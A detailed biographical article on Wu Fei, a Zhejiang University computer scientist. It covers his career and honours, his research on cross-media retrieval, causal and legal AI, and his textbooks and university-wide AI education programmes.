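# Wu Fei, computer scientist and AI educator at Zhejiang University

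## Who is Wu Fei, and what posts and honours has he held?

Wu Fei (吴飞, born October 1973) is a Chinese computer scientist and professor at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. He is also dean of its Undergraduate School, which runs undergraduate teaching across all departments. He researches cross-media computing, which develops methods for computers to relate and reason over text, images, video and sound together. Outside that field, he is probably best known for his textbooks. According to *Prof. WU Fei* (2022), a profile Zhejiang University published when he won its top teaching award, students across China use his *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms*, and high schools in more than ten provinces and municipalities use another of his books.

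He matters to AI education in China because he writes the teaching material and runs the office that decides how a large university teaches AI. In 2019 Zhejiang University was among the first 35 universities in the country to set up an undergraduate major in AI. It later made an AI course compulsory for undergraduates in every subject, starting with those who entered in 2024. Ji (2025) reported in *Zhejiang Daily* that the course had nearly 3,000 students in 58 classes that spring, with 67 teachers from 29 colleges, only a few of them computer scientists. By then other well-known universities were starting their own courses, some after waiting to see how such courses went elsewhere.

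### The other Wu Feis

A second professor at Zhejiang University, who studies journalism, also writes his name 吴飞. He is a former dean of the university's College of Media and International Culture and has written books on Western communication law and on professionalism in journalism.

The two Wu Feis can easily be told apart by subject, but they hold similar honours. Zhejiang University's *吴飞* (2024), the journalism professor's staff page, lists him as a Qiushi Distinguished Professor, a title the computer scientist also holds. Both have won the Baosteel prize for outstanding teachers, the journalism professor in 2010 and the computer scientist in 2019. Both have served on expert bodies under the State Council's system for academic degrees. The journalism professor also has a joint appointment in the university's cybersecurity school, so a computing affiliation isn't enough to identify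 the computer scientist.

Degrees are the safest way to tell the two men apart. The journalism professor's CV, *Wu Fei 吳飛*, published by the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists a master's from Hangzhou University (1992) and a doctorate from Fudan University (2003). The computer scientist turned 19 in 1992, and his own CV lists no study at either university. Their doctorates are only a year apart, so anyone matching by rough dates alone could confuse them.

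A finance professor in Shanghai has the same name. According to Shanghai Advanced Institute of Finance's *吴飞*, he earned his doctorate in Dublin in 2004 and won the Ministry of Education's New Century Excellent Talents title. The computer scientist has that title too, and his team works partly in Shanghai.

### Education

Wu earned a bachelor's degree at Lanzhou University in 1996, a master's at the University of Macau in 1999 and a doctorate at Zhejiang University in 2002. The years come from an undated CV in rough English on Chongqing University's *Academic Committee* page. The CV does not list his degree subjects or supervisors, and the profiles that Zhejiang University published in 2022 and 2026 do not cover his student years.

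The one clue to who supervised Wu's doctorate is *浙江大学跨媒体模型协同计算团队*, Zhejiang University's profile of the cross-media computing team he now leads. It traces the team to a group that Pan Yunhe and Zhuang Yueting trained from around 2000, when Wu was a doctoral student at the university in what became the same field. Either man may have supervised him, but that is a guess, as the profile has no information on who supervised whom.

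He seems to have started teaching before he finished his doctorate in 2002. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学拟推荐 2021 年度华五教学奖*, the teaching award nomination form that also gives his birth month, lists 20 years of undergraduate teaching. That would mean he started in 2001, so either he taught while still a student or the figure is rounded up.

### The year at Berkeley

From October 2009 to August 2010 Wu was a visiting scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, funded by Zhejiang University's New Star Program. His host is not clearly identified. Chongqing University wrote in English that he visited "the US Academy of Sciences and the former head of the Department of Statistics". The Chinese text very likely named one person, a member of the US National Academy of Sciences who had once chaired Berkeley's statistics department, and the translator mistook that person's titles for places and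 left out the name.

The speaker's note to Wu (2019), *从关联分析到因果推理*, a talk on moving from correlation to causal reasoning, gives the same dates and lists him as a visiting scholar in the statistics department. It is the more reliable source on where he was because it accompanied his own talk, in his own language, but it doesn't name his host.

The best candidate is Bin Yu, a statistician who took her first degree at Peking University. According to Wikipedia's *Bin Yu*, she chaired the department from 2009 to 2012, which covers the whole of Wu's visit, and became a member of the National Academy of Sciences in 2014. The CV includes a grant that Wu won in 2016, so somebody wrote or updated it in 2016 or later. By then she was both a former chair and an academy member, though she had been neither in 2009. Her field also overlaps with Wu's interests. The IEEE Information Theory Society describes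 it as statistics and machine learning for high-dimensional data, and Wu lists statistical learning among his interests.

Yu is probably the host, but the evidence is circumstantial. None of these biographies of her mentions Wu, and the garbled sentence would fit any other past chair with a seat in the academy equally well.

### University posts

Wu's CVs list his titles mostly without start or end dates, so the order of his posts has to come from dated documents. For example, Zhejiang University's *关于公布浙江大学 2022-2024 学年示范性基层教学组织名单的通知* (2024), a list of model teaching units from October 2024, names Wu as director of the university's research centre for AI teaching. *让AI回到“人”的尺度* (roughly, "bringing AI back to human scale"), a newspaper article of 27 October 2026 by the reporter Wu Yuexi (2026), quotes him as dean. He held each post in the table on both of the dates shown, and quite possibly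 for years before and after.

| Post | Earliest date | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Professor of computer science | November 2019, speaker's note to Wu's talk | June 2025, Ji |
| Associate dean of computer science | November 2019, same note | November 2019, same note |
| Director, Institute of Artificial Intelligence | November 2019, same note | September 2022, Zhejiang University's profile |
| Director, research centre for AI teaching | October 2024, Zhejiang University's list | October 2024, same list |
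| Dean, Undergraduate School | June 2025, Ji | October 2026, Wu Yuexi |

Wu certainly became a professor earlier than the table suggests. He was very likely a full professor by 2016, because he won a senior national grant that year, though the CVs don't date the promotion. It is less clear when he stopped being associate dean. The 2022 profile doesn't mention the post, but he may have left it by then, or the writer may just have preferred the grander title.

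On the Institute of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute and a different body from the university's newer College of Artificial Intelligence, two sources appear to clash. Zhejiang University called Wu its current director in September 2022. Ji, in June 2025, called him its director "at the time" (时任), and the time in question was December 2019. In that month a second-year chemistry student whom Wu had never met emailed him to ask how to start using AI for drug synthesis. Wu put him in touch with a doctoral student in his group, and two and a half years later took him on for a doctorate, after first turning him down. (Wu had one doctoral place a year to give, and it normally went to a computer scientist or to someone from the university's honours college.)

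Both reports can be right. Ji's wording places Wu in the job in 2019 and implies that he no longer held it in 2025, so he could still have been director in 2022. If so, he stepped down between September 2022 and June 2025. The 2022 profile is strong evidence that he was director then, because the university was describing its own current staff. The evidence that he later left is weaker. It consists of Ji's choice of word and the 2026 team profile, which lists Wu as dean and doesn't mention the institute.

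He probably became dean in the same period. A 2022 university profile praising his teaching doesn't mention that he ran undergraduate education, which it probably would have if he had already held the post. The month of either change is unknown, so it's unclear whether he left one post to take the other. He was still affiliated with the College of Computer Science and Technology in August 2024, when he listed it on a short account of his own textbook that he submitted to a journal (Wu 2024, *Book Review*).

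The dean's job is broad. Zhejiang University's *浙江大学 2022年度“双一流”建设资金项目进展报告* (2023), the Undergraduate School's report on 2022, covers degree programmes, courses, textbooks, teaching staff and classrooms. That year the university had 91 programmes with national "first-class" status and applied to the Ministry of Education to open three more subjects, including archaeology and intelligent sports engineering. The report leaves the name of the person in charge blank, so it doesn't show when Wu became dean. By May 2026 Wu was explaining the school's plans to outsiders. Zhejiang University (2026) quoted him as dean when delegates to a world conference on digital education toured its Future Learning Center, a four-storey building for student projects.

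Wu also has a connection to the university's Shanghai Institute for Advanced Study. Yongwei Wang, a member of his team, is executive deputy director of a "Computing + AI" research centre there, according to his website, *Yongwei Wang's Academic Site*. Another member, Wang Zhihua, joined the institute in 2021 and is deputy director of what looks like the same centre. In January 2021 the institute hosted the launch of a teaching programme that Wu helped to create. Wu may well have held a senior post there himself, because two of his team members hold deputy posts, but neither the 2022 profile nor the 2026 one lists a Shanghai title for him.

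Wu has also held smaller posts. Chongqing University lists him as deputy director of a "Visual Perception Education Department - Microsoft Key Laboratory", which must be a visual perception laboratory that the Ministry of Education and Microsoft backed jointly. He has also been an associate editor of *Multimedia Systems* and has sat on the editorial boards of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering* and *Frontiers of Digital Education*.

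### Talent titles

Chinese academics compete for talent titles (人才称号), which bring research money or a better post. These titles work more like ranks than the prizes a foreign reader may take them for, and holders keep using them long after the money runs out. The 2026 team profile still lists Wu's 2016 grant beside his name.

Different bodies award these honours. The Ministry of Education ran the New Century Excellent Talents programme, which supported promising younger university staff, including some outside the sciences, such as the finance professor. The National Natural Science Foundation of China, the main state funder of basic research, awards the National Science Fund for Distinguished Young Scholars (国家杰出青年科学基金), a research grant for people under 45. The foundation also offers a junior version for "excellent" young scientists. Universities also award their own titles. At Zhejiang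 University, a promising recruit may start as a "Hundred Talents" researcher. Qiushi Distinguished Professor is a title for senior professors.

Departments count these titles much as they count professors. Wuhan University's *Overview* of its School of Artificial Intelligence lists 38 full-time teachers and postdoctoral researchers, including one member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, two holders of the Distinguished Young Scholars grant and six "national-level young talents". Zhejiang University presents Wu's team in a similar way, with holders of the Distinguished grant at the top, then holders of the Excellent grant, then core members. It says four core members have become "national-level talents" and another five have become national-level young talents, mostly without naming the scheme. A title therefore helps the employer as well as the holder, because the department can use it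 in its publicity.

Wu won the New Century title in 2011, the year after he came back from Berkeley, and the Distinguished Young Scholars grant in 2016, the year he turned 43. The grant is the stronger evidence of his standing, because a national funder chose him over candidates from other universities. The Wuhan figures suggest that few people have it, even in a well-staffed AI school. Chongqing University calls it the "National Outstanding Youth Fund", which a reader could easily confuse with the junior grant, but the Chinese wording in the speaker's note to Wu's 2019 talk shows that he won the senior one.

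The date of the Qiushi professorship is the least certain of the three, but Wu held it by November 2019. The Chongqing CV, which may be older, lists him as a "special professor", presumably a literal translation of the same title (特聘教授). Because the professorship comes from his own employer, it shows that Zhejiang University values him highly but is weaker evidence of how outsiders rate his research.

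## What has he researched, and with whom?

Most of Wu's research has come from one group at Zhejiang University, which he probably joined as a doctoral student and now leads. The group first studied ways to search pictures, sound and text together. It later took up causal inference and now works mostly on large AI models for particular fields, such as law and education.

### The group that Pan and Zhuang built

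Pan Yunhe, an AI researcher born in 1946, was president of Zhejiang University from 1995 to 2006 and then executive vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Engineering until 2014. Zhuang Yueting is a professor at the university and a former dean of its computer science college. The university lists his fields as AI, multimedia analysis and digital libraries. Pan was running the university when the group began, around 2000, so Zhuang very likely did most of the day-to-day supervision.

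Wu's early papers are consistent with this. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, distinguishes 28 people with his name and lists him as *Fei Wu 0001*. His earliest paper there, from 2002, is about searching audio recordings, and Zhuang is a co-author. Pan first appears in 2003, on papers about searching recordings of human movement. Zhuang co-wrote all eight papers listed through the end of 2004, and Pan co-wrote four. Zhuang is the better guess if one of them supervised Wu's doctorate, but DBLP covers few Chinese-language journals and a fuller list might look different.

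The gap between the number of papers Wu wrote with Zhuang and the number he wrote with Pan later widened. AMiner, a website that compiles researchers' publications automatically, lists 253 with Zhuang and 27 with Pan. Its totals are unreliable because they include papers with two animal scientists that must be by another Fei Wu, but a gap that large is probably real. Pan and Wu have also worked together on teaching, including on a textbook series that Pan heads.

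### Matching pictures to text

Cross-media retrieval lets a person search for pictures with text, or for text with a picture. A computer can't compare the two directly because it stores them as different kinds of numbers, so cross-media retrieval has to find another way to match them.

Wu has a fair claim to have helped start the field of cross-media retrieval. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2017), in *A New Evaluation Protocol and Benchmarking Results for Extendable Cross-media Retrieval*, credit "Wu et al." with the first definition of the task and the earliest model for it. That model treats the picture, text and sound on one web page as a single unit and compares whole units, which makes it rather inflexible. The credit very likely refers to a 2005 paper that Wu wrote with Zhuang, Pan and Yang Yi. Yang, a regular co-author, then led several follow-up papers and is now a core member of Wu's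 team. The credit may not be entirely independent, because one of Liu's co-authors is a Yi Yang in Sydney who is probably the same man.

*Cross-Media Semantic Representation via Bi-directional Learning to Rank* (2013), a later paper by Wu, Lu and colleagues, illustrates how the method works. It used 2,866 pictures from Wikipedia, each with a paragraph of text. The co-authors included Zhuang, Shuicheng Yan of the National University of Singapore and Yong Rui of Microsoft Research Asia.

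They first turned each paragraph into a list of 5,000 numbers, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary. They turned each picture into 1,000 numbers, which count how often certain small visual patterns occur in it. The system then learns two tables of weights, U for text and V for pictures, which convert both lists into much shorter lists of equal length. The score for a text *t* and a picture *p* is the dot product of the two short lists:

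$$f(t,p) = (Ut)^\top (Vp)$$

Suppose the short lists have two numbers. A paragraph about a cathedral becomes (3, 1), a photo of a cathedral (2, 1) and a photo of a footballer (−1, 2). The cathedral photo scores 3×2 + 1×1 = 7 and the footballer photo scores 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1, so the cathedral photo comes first. The real lists had 5 to 200 numbers, with the length chosen by trial on separate data.

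To train the system, the researchers gave it a paragraph and 40 random pictures, and counted a picture as relevant if it belonged to the same one of ten subjects, such as art or geography. U and V start random. The training program finds the wrong orderings that the current weights score highest, then adjusts the weights until the right ordering scores higher by a margin, which must be larger for worse orderings. It repeats this until the weights stop improving much, usually within 200 rounds. Wu's method trains on text-to-picture and picture-to-text search at once, so a single model can handle both. Earlier ranking methods trained in only one direction.

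The paper's measure of success is average precision, which is 1 if every relevant item comes ahead of every irrelevant one. If there are two relevant pictures and they come first and third, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. Counting the top 50 results, the best earlier method averaged 0.309 over all the text queries and Wu's averaged 0.398. A one-way version of his method averaged 0.366, so training in both directions accounts for about a third of the gain. For picture queries, two-way training raised the score from 0.257 to 0.260 on the top 50 results and from 0.223 to 0.253 over the full ranking.

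The method did less well on a second collection, which had 133,208 photos with about eight user-supplied tags each. It was still the best at finding photos from text, but an older method and the one-way version were both slightly better at finding text from photos. Wu and colleagues suggest that the shared short lists help most with long texts, where writers use different words for the same thing.

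The test also has a problem. A picture only has to share a broad subject with the text to count as a match, and the system has seen all ten subjects in training. When Liu and colleagues tried other methods on subjects missing from the training data, performance fell noticeably. They also found that guessing each item's subject, and returning everything with the same guess, did very well on the old kind of test. They don't list Wu's method among those they compared, but they used the same Wikipedia collection, so the test probably overstates how well his method works too.

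The work still had some influence. *An Overview of Cross-media Retrieval* (2017), a survey of the field, describes four ranking methods for pictures and text. Wu was an author of three of them, going by the names and titles in DBLP. According to the survey, most of these methods handle only two kinds of media, and ranking three or more together was still an open problem.

DBLP also lists a 2010 paper that Wu wrote with a Bin Yu on sparse statistical methods, which make a model rely on only a few of the measurements available to it. Bin Yu is a common name, but the date and subject both fit the Berkeley statistician, which makes it considerably more likely that she hosted Wu during his year there. Wu and his co-authors later published a series of papers applying sparse methods to labelling images.

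### From correlation to causes

Retrieval systems learn which things go together, which isn't the same as learning what causes what. If doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, the people who take it may die more often than those who don't, even if the drug helps.

In his November 2019 talk in Hong Kong, Wu proposed moving from association to causation by combining three kinds of AI: reasoning from stated knowledge, statistical learning from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. The drug example suggests a reason for this choice, though his abstract doesn't explain it. Data alone can't settle whether the drug works. Knowing that sicker patients get it helps, and giving it to some patients at random and seeing what happens helps even more. The abstract describes no method or experiment, so it's best read as a research plan.

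Much of Wu's causal work since then has been with Kuang Kun, an associate professor who specialises in causal AI and its use in law. AMiner ranks Kuang second among Wu's co-authors, after Zhuang. Several of Wu and Kuang's papers address a harder form of the drug problem, in which nobody recorded how sick the patients were. A 2025 paper uses instrumental variables, which are factors, as distance to a clinic might be, that affect who gets a treatment but have no other effect on the outcome.

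Wu has also worked on the part of the plan about knowledge. In 2025 he, Yang Yi and Wenguan Wang published a survey of neuro-symbolic computing, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. In 2024 he and Peter Spirtes, a founder of causal discovery, co-wrote the introduction to a journal's special issue on causality, so he has at least some standing among specialists abroad.

It is hard to say how much of the recent research is Wu's own. He was first author of the 2013 paper. By late April 2025, DBLP listed seven of his 2025 conference papers. He was last author on six, the usual place for the senior researcher who runs the group, and Kuang co-authored five. Wu probably does more now to choose problems, raise money and supervise than to work out the methods himself. DBLP lists 150 journal articles and 286 conference papers under his name in total, but a few look like other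 people's, such as one on estimating maize yields from drones.

### Splitting work between the cloud and the phone

More recently, the group has specialised in dividing tasks between a large model on a company's servers and a small one on a phone or other device. In a shopping app, for example, the large model could pick a few hundred products that suit a customer, and the small one could reorder them after every tap. The customer wouldn't have to wait for the server, and the company would run its expensive model less often.

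Zhang Shengyu, who specialises in getting large and small models to work together, is a regular co-author in this area. In 2025 he, Wu, Kuang and others published a paper on this kind of recommendation system, with Zheqi Lv as first author. Another approach is distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. The group published a paper in 2024 on distillation for cases where the small model has to use a different kind of data from the large one.

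Wu's team calls the whole programme "cross-media model collaborative computing" and says it grew naturally out of the early work, but the link is a bit loose. The 2013 method made two kinds of data comparable, while the newer systems split a job between two models, often with no pictures involved. The team also describes a working platform for cloud and device models but gives no figures for its speed, cost or accuracy, so the papers are better evidence than the description.

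### Courts and AI-generated media

Zhihai-Luwen (智海-录问) is an open-source language model for law. It shares the Zhihai name with a teaching platform that Wu Fei helped create, but Wu Yiquan, a researcher at the university's law school with a doctorate in computer science, led its development. He also led work on a law school platform with more than 100 AI agents. According to his team, Zhihai-Luwen has been used more than 130,000 times. That figure (人次) includes repeat uses, so the number of different people may be much lower.

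The group has published a lot of research on legal AI. Some papers are about drafting the "court view", the part of a Chinese judgment in which the court gives its reasons, and another is about distinguishing criminal charges that are easy to confuse. Gan Leilei, who works on the Zhihai series of language models, wrote a 2025 paper with Wu, Kuang and others on making answers to legal questions more factual. That is probably the most important problem for such a model, because it can invent a law or a case and a non-lawyer may not notice. The team doesn't name the courts that use its systems or say how often the systems are wrong. The usage figure shows that people are interested in Zhihai-Luwen but isn't evidence that its legal advice is good.

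Wang Yongwei worked with Zhejiang's provincial broadcaster to build the group's detector of AI-generated media, 中国蓝AI智鉴 (roughly, "China Blue AI Authenticator"). It handles several kinds of media, and the team says it has carried out more than a million checks for the public. The team hasn't given an error rate, which matters more than the number of checks because a detector that often calls real footage fake could do harm. Wang now belongs to the College of Media and International Culture, where another Wu Fei, a journalism professor, was once dean, so a "Wu Fei" in news about the detector could be either man.

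Other members apply AI to other fields. Huang Zhengxing works on medical AI. Two papers from 2024 are about retrosynthesis, working backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it. This is close to what the chemistry student emailed Wu about in 2019. Wu, Zhang Shengyu and others have also used AI to piece together fragments of ancient manuscripts from Dunhuang, in north-west China.

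### Research prizes

Wu's team lists four first prizes from 2021 to 2024 for "scientific and technological progress", a category for applied work. Wu is the first-named winner of each.

| Year | Awarding body | Work | Co-winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (or 2022) | Chinese Institute of Electronics | Platform for very large graph neural networks | Yang Hongxia, Zhou Jingren, Li Xi, Kuang Kun and 10 others |
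| 2022 | Ministry of Education | Graph neural networks split between cloud and devices | Li Xi, Yang Hongxia, Kuang Kun, Yang Yang and 16 others |
| 2024 | Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (Wu Wenjun prize) | AI platform for courts | Kuang Kun, Yang Yang, Gan Leilei, Wang Yongwei and 10 others |
| 2024 | Zhejiang Province | Platform for models working together in particular fields | Yang Yi, Kuang Kun, Zhang Shengyu, Wu Yiquan and 7 or 8 others |

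The last count is uncertain because the list has the name Zheng Bo twice, which could mean two people or a typing error.

The team dates the electronics prize to 2021 in its list of awards and to 2022 in Wu's biography. The earlier year is more likely, because the list gives the project and winners for each prize separately, while the biography covers several prizes in one sentence. The institute may also have presented its 2021 prize in 2022, which would explain both dates.

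The electronics prize and the ministry's prize may be for much the same work. Both are for graph neural networks, which learn from data about linked things, such as shoppers and the products they buy, and nine of Wu's 14 co-winners for the electronics prize also shared the ministry's. Some co-winners come from industry. AMiner lists Yang Hongxia at ByteDance and Sun Changlong, who shared two of the prizes, at Alibaba. Kuang is the only person besides Wu to have won all four prizes.

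## What has he done for AI education?

Wu started with his own courses and books, then helped build programmes for students outside computer science. Dozens of other teachers run those programmes, so his contribution to them is harder to establish.

### Books for three audiences

Wu's main university textbook is *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence: Models and Algorithms* (人工智能导论：模型与算法). It very likely came out in May 2020, the date given in Zhejiang University's 2021 nomination form, which also lists the publisher as Higher Education Press. The university's 2022 profile gives autumn 2019, but the form is older and more exact. The profile's writer may have confused the book with Wu's high-school textbook, which came out in December 2019.

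The university textbook later won a first prize in the second round of China's national textbook awards, according to the 2026 team profile. The prize is better evidence of the book's quality than praise from Wu's employer.

The high-school book, *人工智能初步* (roughly, "First Steps in Artificial Intelligence"), covers an optional part of the information technology course. Chen Jingyuan, a member of Wu's team, reports in slides on training people in AI and related fields (*人工智能及其交叉人才培养*, 2023) that the book is used in all of Zhejiang and in ten other provinces and municipalities, including Beijing and Gansu. Chen doesn't give the number of schools or pupils, so a province could be included because of a handful of schools.

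Wu wrote *走进人工智能* (roughly, "Stepping into Artificial Intelligence") for general readers. It explains the basics through history and stories about people, and discusses how AI combines with other subjects. It is probably the print version of an audiobook for schoolchildren that had more than 100,000 plays on the podcast platform Ximalaya by September 2022. The university announced a print edition of the audiobook for that October, but translated the audiobook's title differently. The number of listeners may be much smaller than the number of plays, since one child can play many episodes.

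### The textbook series and the online course

*Models and Algorithms* belongs to a series on "new-generation" AI from the same publisher. Pan Yunhe, who helped found Wu's research group, chairs the editorial board. Wu is a member and one of its two secretaries, so he probably does much of the coordination.

The board planned 25 books on theory and 10 on practice. Peking University's *Zhejiang University’s High-level AI Textbook Series*, an undated summary, gives the numbers as 25 and 11. Chen's 2023 list has the same numbers of titles, though it may include books that were then unfinished. In 2025 Pan, Wu and 13 colleagues won a special prize for teaching achievement from Zhejiang Province for their textbooks, digital teaching and training of students in AI.

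Wu's online course, also called *Models and Algorithms*, is older than the textbook. It opened in November 2018 on a national platform for university courses and was among the first online courses to win national "first-class" status. Chen's figures for the first nine runs add up to 143,674 enrolments. The largest run, with 29,191, began in February 2020, when the pandemic had closed Chinese campuses. The ninth, which ended in January 2023, had 8,506.

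The nomination form gives a total of nearly 150,000 enrolments after seven runs, but Chen's figures for those runs add up to about 126,000. Many people who enrol in a free online course never finish it, and neither source gives the number who did.

Wu also taught AI in person, in 48-hour courses that the university rated "excellent" three years in a row. He had earlier won a national award for computer science teachers in 2018, and the Baosteel prize and a mentoring award from the Ministry of Education's programme for outstanding students in 2019. These earlier teaching prizes were probably for this kind of work.

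### The 101 Plan

The Ministry of Education launched the 101 Plan in December 2021 to improve undergraduate teaching in computer science. John Hopcroft, an American computer scientist and Turing Award winner, had suggested it. The name refers both to binary numbers and to "101", the usual number for an introductory course at American universities.

The plan started with 33 leading universities and 12 core courses. Each course has a lead university, which recruits teachers from other universities, divides the subject into about 50 topics and writes teaching material for each. Experienced teachers sit in on lectures and discuss them with the lecturer afterwards. *Zhejiang Daily* reported in April 2026 that the ministry had since extended the approach to other subjects, including mechanics in 2024.

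Wu leads the core course on AI, *人工智能引论* ("Introduction to Artificial Intelligence"). According to Chen, Wu's team has 40 teachers from 15 universities. By May 2023 they had divided the subject into 61 topics, with an hour of teaching for each. Knowledge and reasoning got eight hours, search and reinforcement learning got seven each, and machine learning got seven basic hours and five advanced ones. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, don't appear in the outline, although ChatGPT had been out for six months.

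Wu and Pan edited the course's textbook, whose ten chapters closely follow the outline. Wu wrote in 2024 that Hopcroft, Bart Selman of Cornell and Stuart Russell of Berkeley had guided and reviewed it. A language model called wisdomBot-Sanle answers students' questions about the book and generates new ones. This book and *Models and Algorithms* are both on the national list of planned undergraduate textbooks.

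Wu is one of the plan's course leaders but does not head it. According to Harbin Institute of Technology, when the organisers applied for a Beijing teaching prize, they listed 21 contributors, including Wu, with two Peking University professors at the top. Wu also helped explain the plan to other educators. In *面向未来的人工智能人才培养方案*, a paper on training people in AI, Hopcroft and Wu (2024) described how the plan works and proposed organising teaching materials into "portfolios" around its topics.

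Zheng Nanning of Xi'an Jiaotong University leads the ministry's separate 101 Plan for AI, according to China Daily's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025).

### AI+X and the Zhihai platform

The AI+X micro-programme is a short course of study in AI for students of other subjects. Zhejiang University set it up with Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong, Nanjing and Tongji universities and the University of Science and Technology of China. The companies Huawei, Baidu and SenseTime also joined. The partners announced it in January 2021 and began teaching that April.

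Students choose from a shared list of mostly online courses. All six universities recognise the credits and sign the certificate. It takes at least seven courses and 12 credits, which students can spread over one or two years. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Design of Embedded Interdisciplinary Educational Program*, set out the rules:

- six credits of foundations, with at least two each in AI and machine learning, programming frameworks, and lectures on new research
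- four credits from at least two specialist areas, such as robotics or intelligent decision-making
- one credit of practical work, in a course that a company runs or helps to run
- one credit on AI in another field

A law student could take three foundation courses, along with natural language processing, game theory, Baidu's course on deep learning and a course on AI and law. The teaching is mainly about AI, with examples from other fields, so students have to work out much of the connection to their own subject themselves.

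Students do the practical work on Zhihai Mo, the training site of the Zhihai (智海) teaching platform. It provides data, example code and computing power in the browser, so students can change a program and train a model without buying special hardware. In one exercise, they predict how carbon dioxide emissions affect global warming. Zhejiang University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which Wu directed at the time, launched Zhihai in July 2020. Xiao Jun, a colleague at the institute, heads the national project that funds its development.

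More than 2,000 students applied for the first 300 places on AI+X. In April 2022, a year after teaching began, 66 students received certificates. The others could still have had a year left, so the final completion rate may have been higher than 22%. Zhang and colleagues also report 66 in their 2024 paper, but don't say how many others finished later or dropped out.

They also report that more than 84% of the first graduates were going on to further study, over half of them in fields related to AI. This is weak evidence that the programme changed anyone's plans, because students competed for places and 94% of the graduates who answered a survey had joined to prepare for interdisciplinary research. The researchers also belonged to the national Zhihai project, so they weren't outsiders. The chemistry student who had emailed Wu in 2019 graduated from AI+X before starting his doctorate in Wu's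 group.

Wu co-founded the programme and taught its introductory course in 2021. That year he and two colleagues described the programme in an American computing magazine (Wu, He and Wu, 2021, *AI+X micro-program fosters interdisciplinary skills in China*). In 2022 he was one of two winners of Zhejiang University's top teaching prize, the Yongping award for distinguished teaching, which came with 1 million yuan. In its profile of him for the award, the university discussed AI+X, Zhihai and his books.

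Five of the six universities, all but Tongji, relaunched AI+X as a larger "micro-major" in March 2025. The new rules, Zhejiang University's *2025年“AI + X”微专业培养方案* (2025), raised the requirement to 15 credits, including two company courses. The companies now include Nvidia and Alibaba Cloud. Most courses end in an in-person written exam, whereas the original programme relied on online tests, reports and projects. Applicants need to be good at mathematics and should know a programming language.

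### A compulsory course for every subject

AI+X had places for only a few hundred volunteers, so most students needed another way to learn about AI. At least a dozen colleges at Zhejiang University had phoned Wu to ask for computer scientists to teach it. He told Ji that the university should teach what society needs, and that students shouldn't hear about AI everywhere except in class. He also told Xinhua Silk Road, a state news service, that using AI is "a skill that everyone should acquire."

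The university set up its research centre for AI teaching in March 2024. Later that year it trialled the course "Foundations of AI" (人工智能基础) before making it compulsory. The course replaced an existing computing requirement. The fields of study in the table come from Ji and are for spring 2025. The rest comes from *Designing AI Literacy Curriculum for Multidisciplinary Undergraduates* (Gong, Chen and Ye, 2025), a study of the trial.

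| Version | Fields of study | Programming needed | Main aim | Marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Science, engineering, agriculture, medicine | Python or C | Understand and improve AI code | 67.5% exam, 32.5% project, up to 20% bonus |
| B | Social sciences | Python | Use AI tools and open-source algorithms in research | 60% exam, 30% assignments or project, 10% talk |
| C | Humanities and arts | None | Grasp the basic ideas and choose suitable tools | 40% exam, 30% assignments, 30% project |

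Students can choose a harder version than the one for their field. One first-year student of Japanese moved from Version C to Version B because he wanted to learn some coding. Version C devoted half of its 32 hours to AI tools, practical cases and student projects, including four hours on large language models.

Classes in spring 2025 had about 50 students each, and nearly all the teachers came from outside computer science. The teachers shared textbooks, slides, assignments and exams, but the Undergraduate School also asked them to bring in their own subjects. An environmental scientist compared machine learning to shopping for food and cooking it. Mao Ruohan, a museum specialist with no training in AI, spent five or six hours preparing each 90-minute class. The leader of the version C team used him to test whether the materials were ready, reasoning that they were if Mao could teach from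 them.

This solved the staffing problem, but a teacher who learned the subject a few months earlier may explain it well to beginners and still struggle with a hard question. Ji's examples are all encouraging, but they come from a newspaper feature and can't show how good the typical class was.

The course team also surveyed 901 randomly chosen first-year students between September and December 2024. About 86% had not studied AI before, and around 95% thought they needed to. More than 70% of students in science and information fields wanted technical skills such as programming, while over 80% of those in humanities and medicine hoped the course would help their careers. The survey shows demand for the course, but the university had probably decided to make it compulsory before the results were in.

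As head of the research centre and dean, Wu mainly organised and promoted the course. Other people led the teams that wrote and taught its three versions. Chen, for example, is deputy head of the group that develops the university's general AI courses.

### Do students learn more?

The two studies of these programmes do not measure learning directly. Zhang and colleagues interviewed five AI+X teachers and collected documents. In a survey, Gong and colleagues asked 246 students in the trial of Foundations of AI how much it had improved their AI literacy, the knowledge and judgement a non-specialist needs to use AI responsibly. Over 70% found it helpful, and 29% found it very helpful.

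These are good ratings for a new course, but students can enjoy a course without learning much from it. The students in the trial had also chosen to take part, whereas the course was compulsory for later students. Some members of the research team had helped to design or teach the course. A better study would give students the same test before and after the course, and compare them with similar students who hadn't taken it. Exam marks alone wouldn't be enough, because some students knew more than others when they started.

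Gong and colleagues report that many students misjudged their own level, picked a version that was too hard or too easy, and then lost time switching or dropping out. The teachers wanted a self-assessment and a guide to choosing a version before the course became compulsory. The university now assigns students a version by field, which should help, though history students who can code still start in the same class as those who have never tried.

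### AI STEP and the international network

AI STEP, which the Undergraduate School launched in 2025, extends this work to all undergraduate education. It aims for students to understand AI, use it, innovate with it and govern it well. By October 2026, teachers from 28 departments had completed training, and the university had 220 courses combining AI with other subjects and 27 AI textbooks, according to Wu Yuexi.

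The number of courses seems to have grown quickly. Peking University's *Zhejiang University's General AI Curriculum*, an undated summary from 2024 or later, gives the number as "at least 100". Some of the growth may come from relabelling, though. The 2025 rules for AI+X count a course on planning museum exhibitions as interdisciplinary AI, and it isn't clear from the title how much AI the course contains. As dean, Wu is responsible for the plan, but it isn't clear how much of it he designed.

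In November 2025, Chinese and foreign universities launched a network for AI teaching at a forum in Hangzhou, with 78 founding members. They plan to publish a white paper on AI literacy and develop open courses and AI+X micro-programmes, according to China Daily's *World University Presidents Forum in Hangzhou discusses AI in education* (2025). They also adopted a framework called STEP, here short for "Start, Train, Explore, Progress". The network clearly borrows from programmes that Wu helped to create or now runs. But China Daily doesn't mention him and quotes the university's president on AI STEP, so he may have had no direct role in setting up the network.

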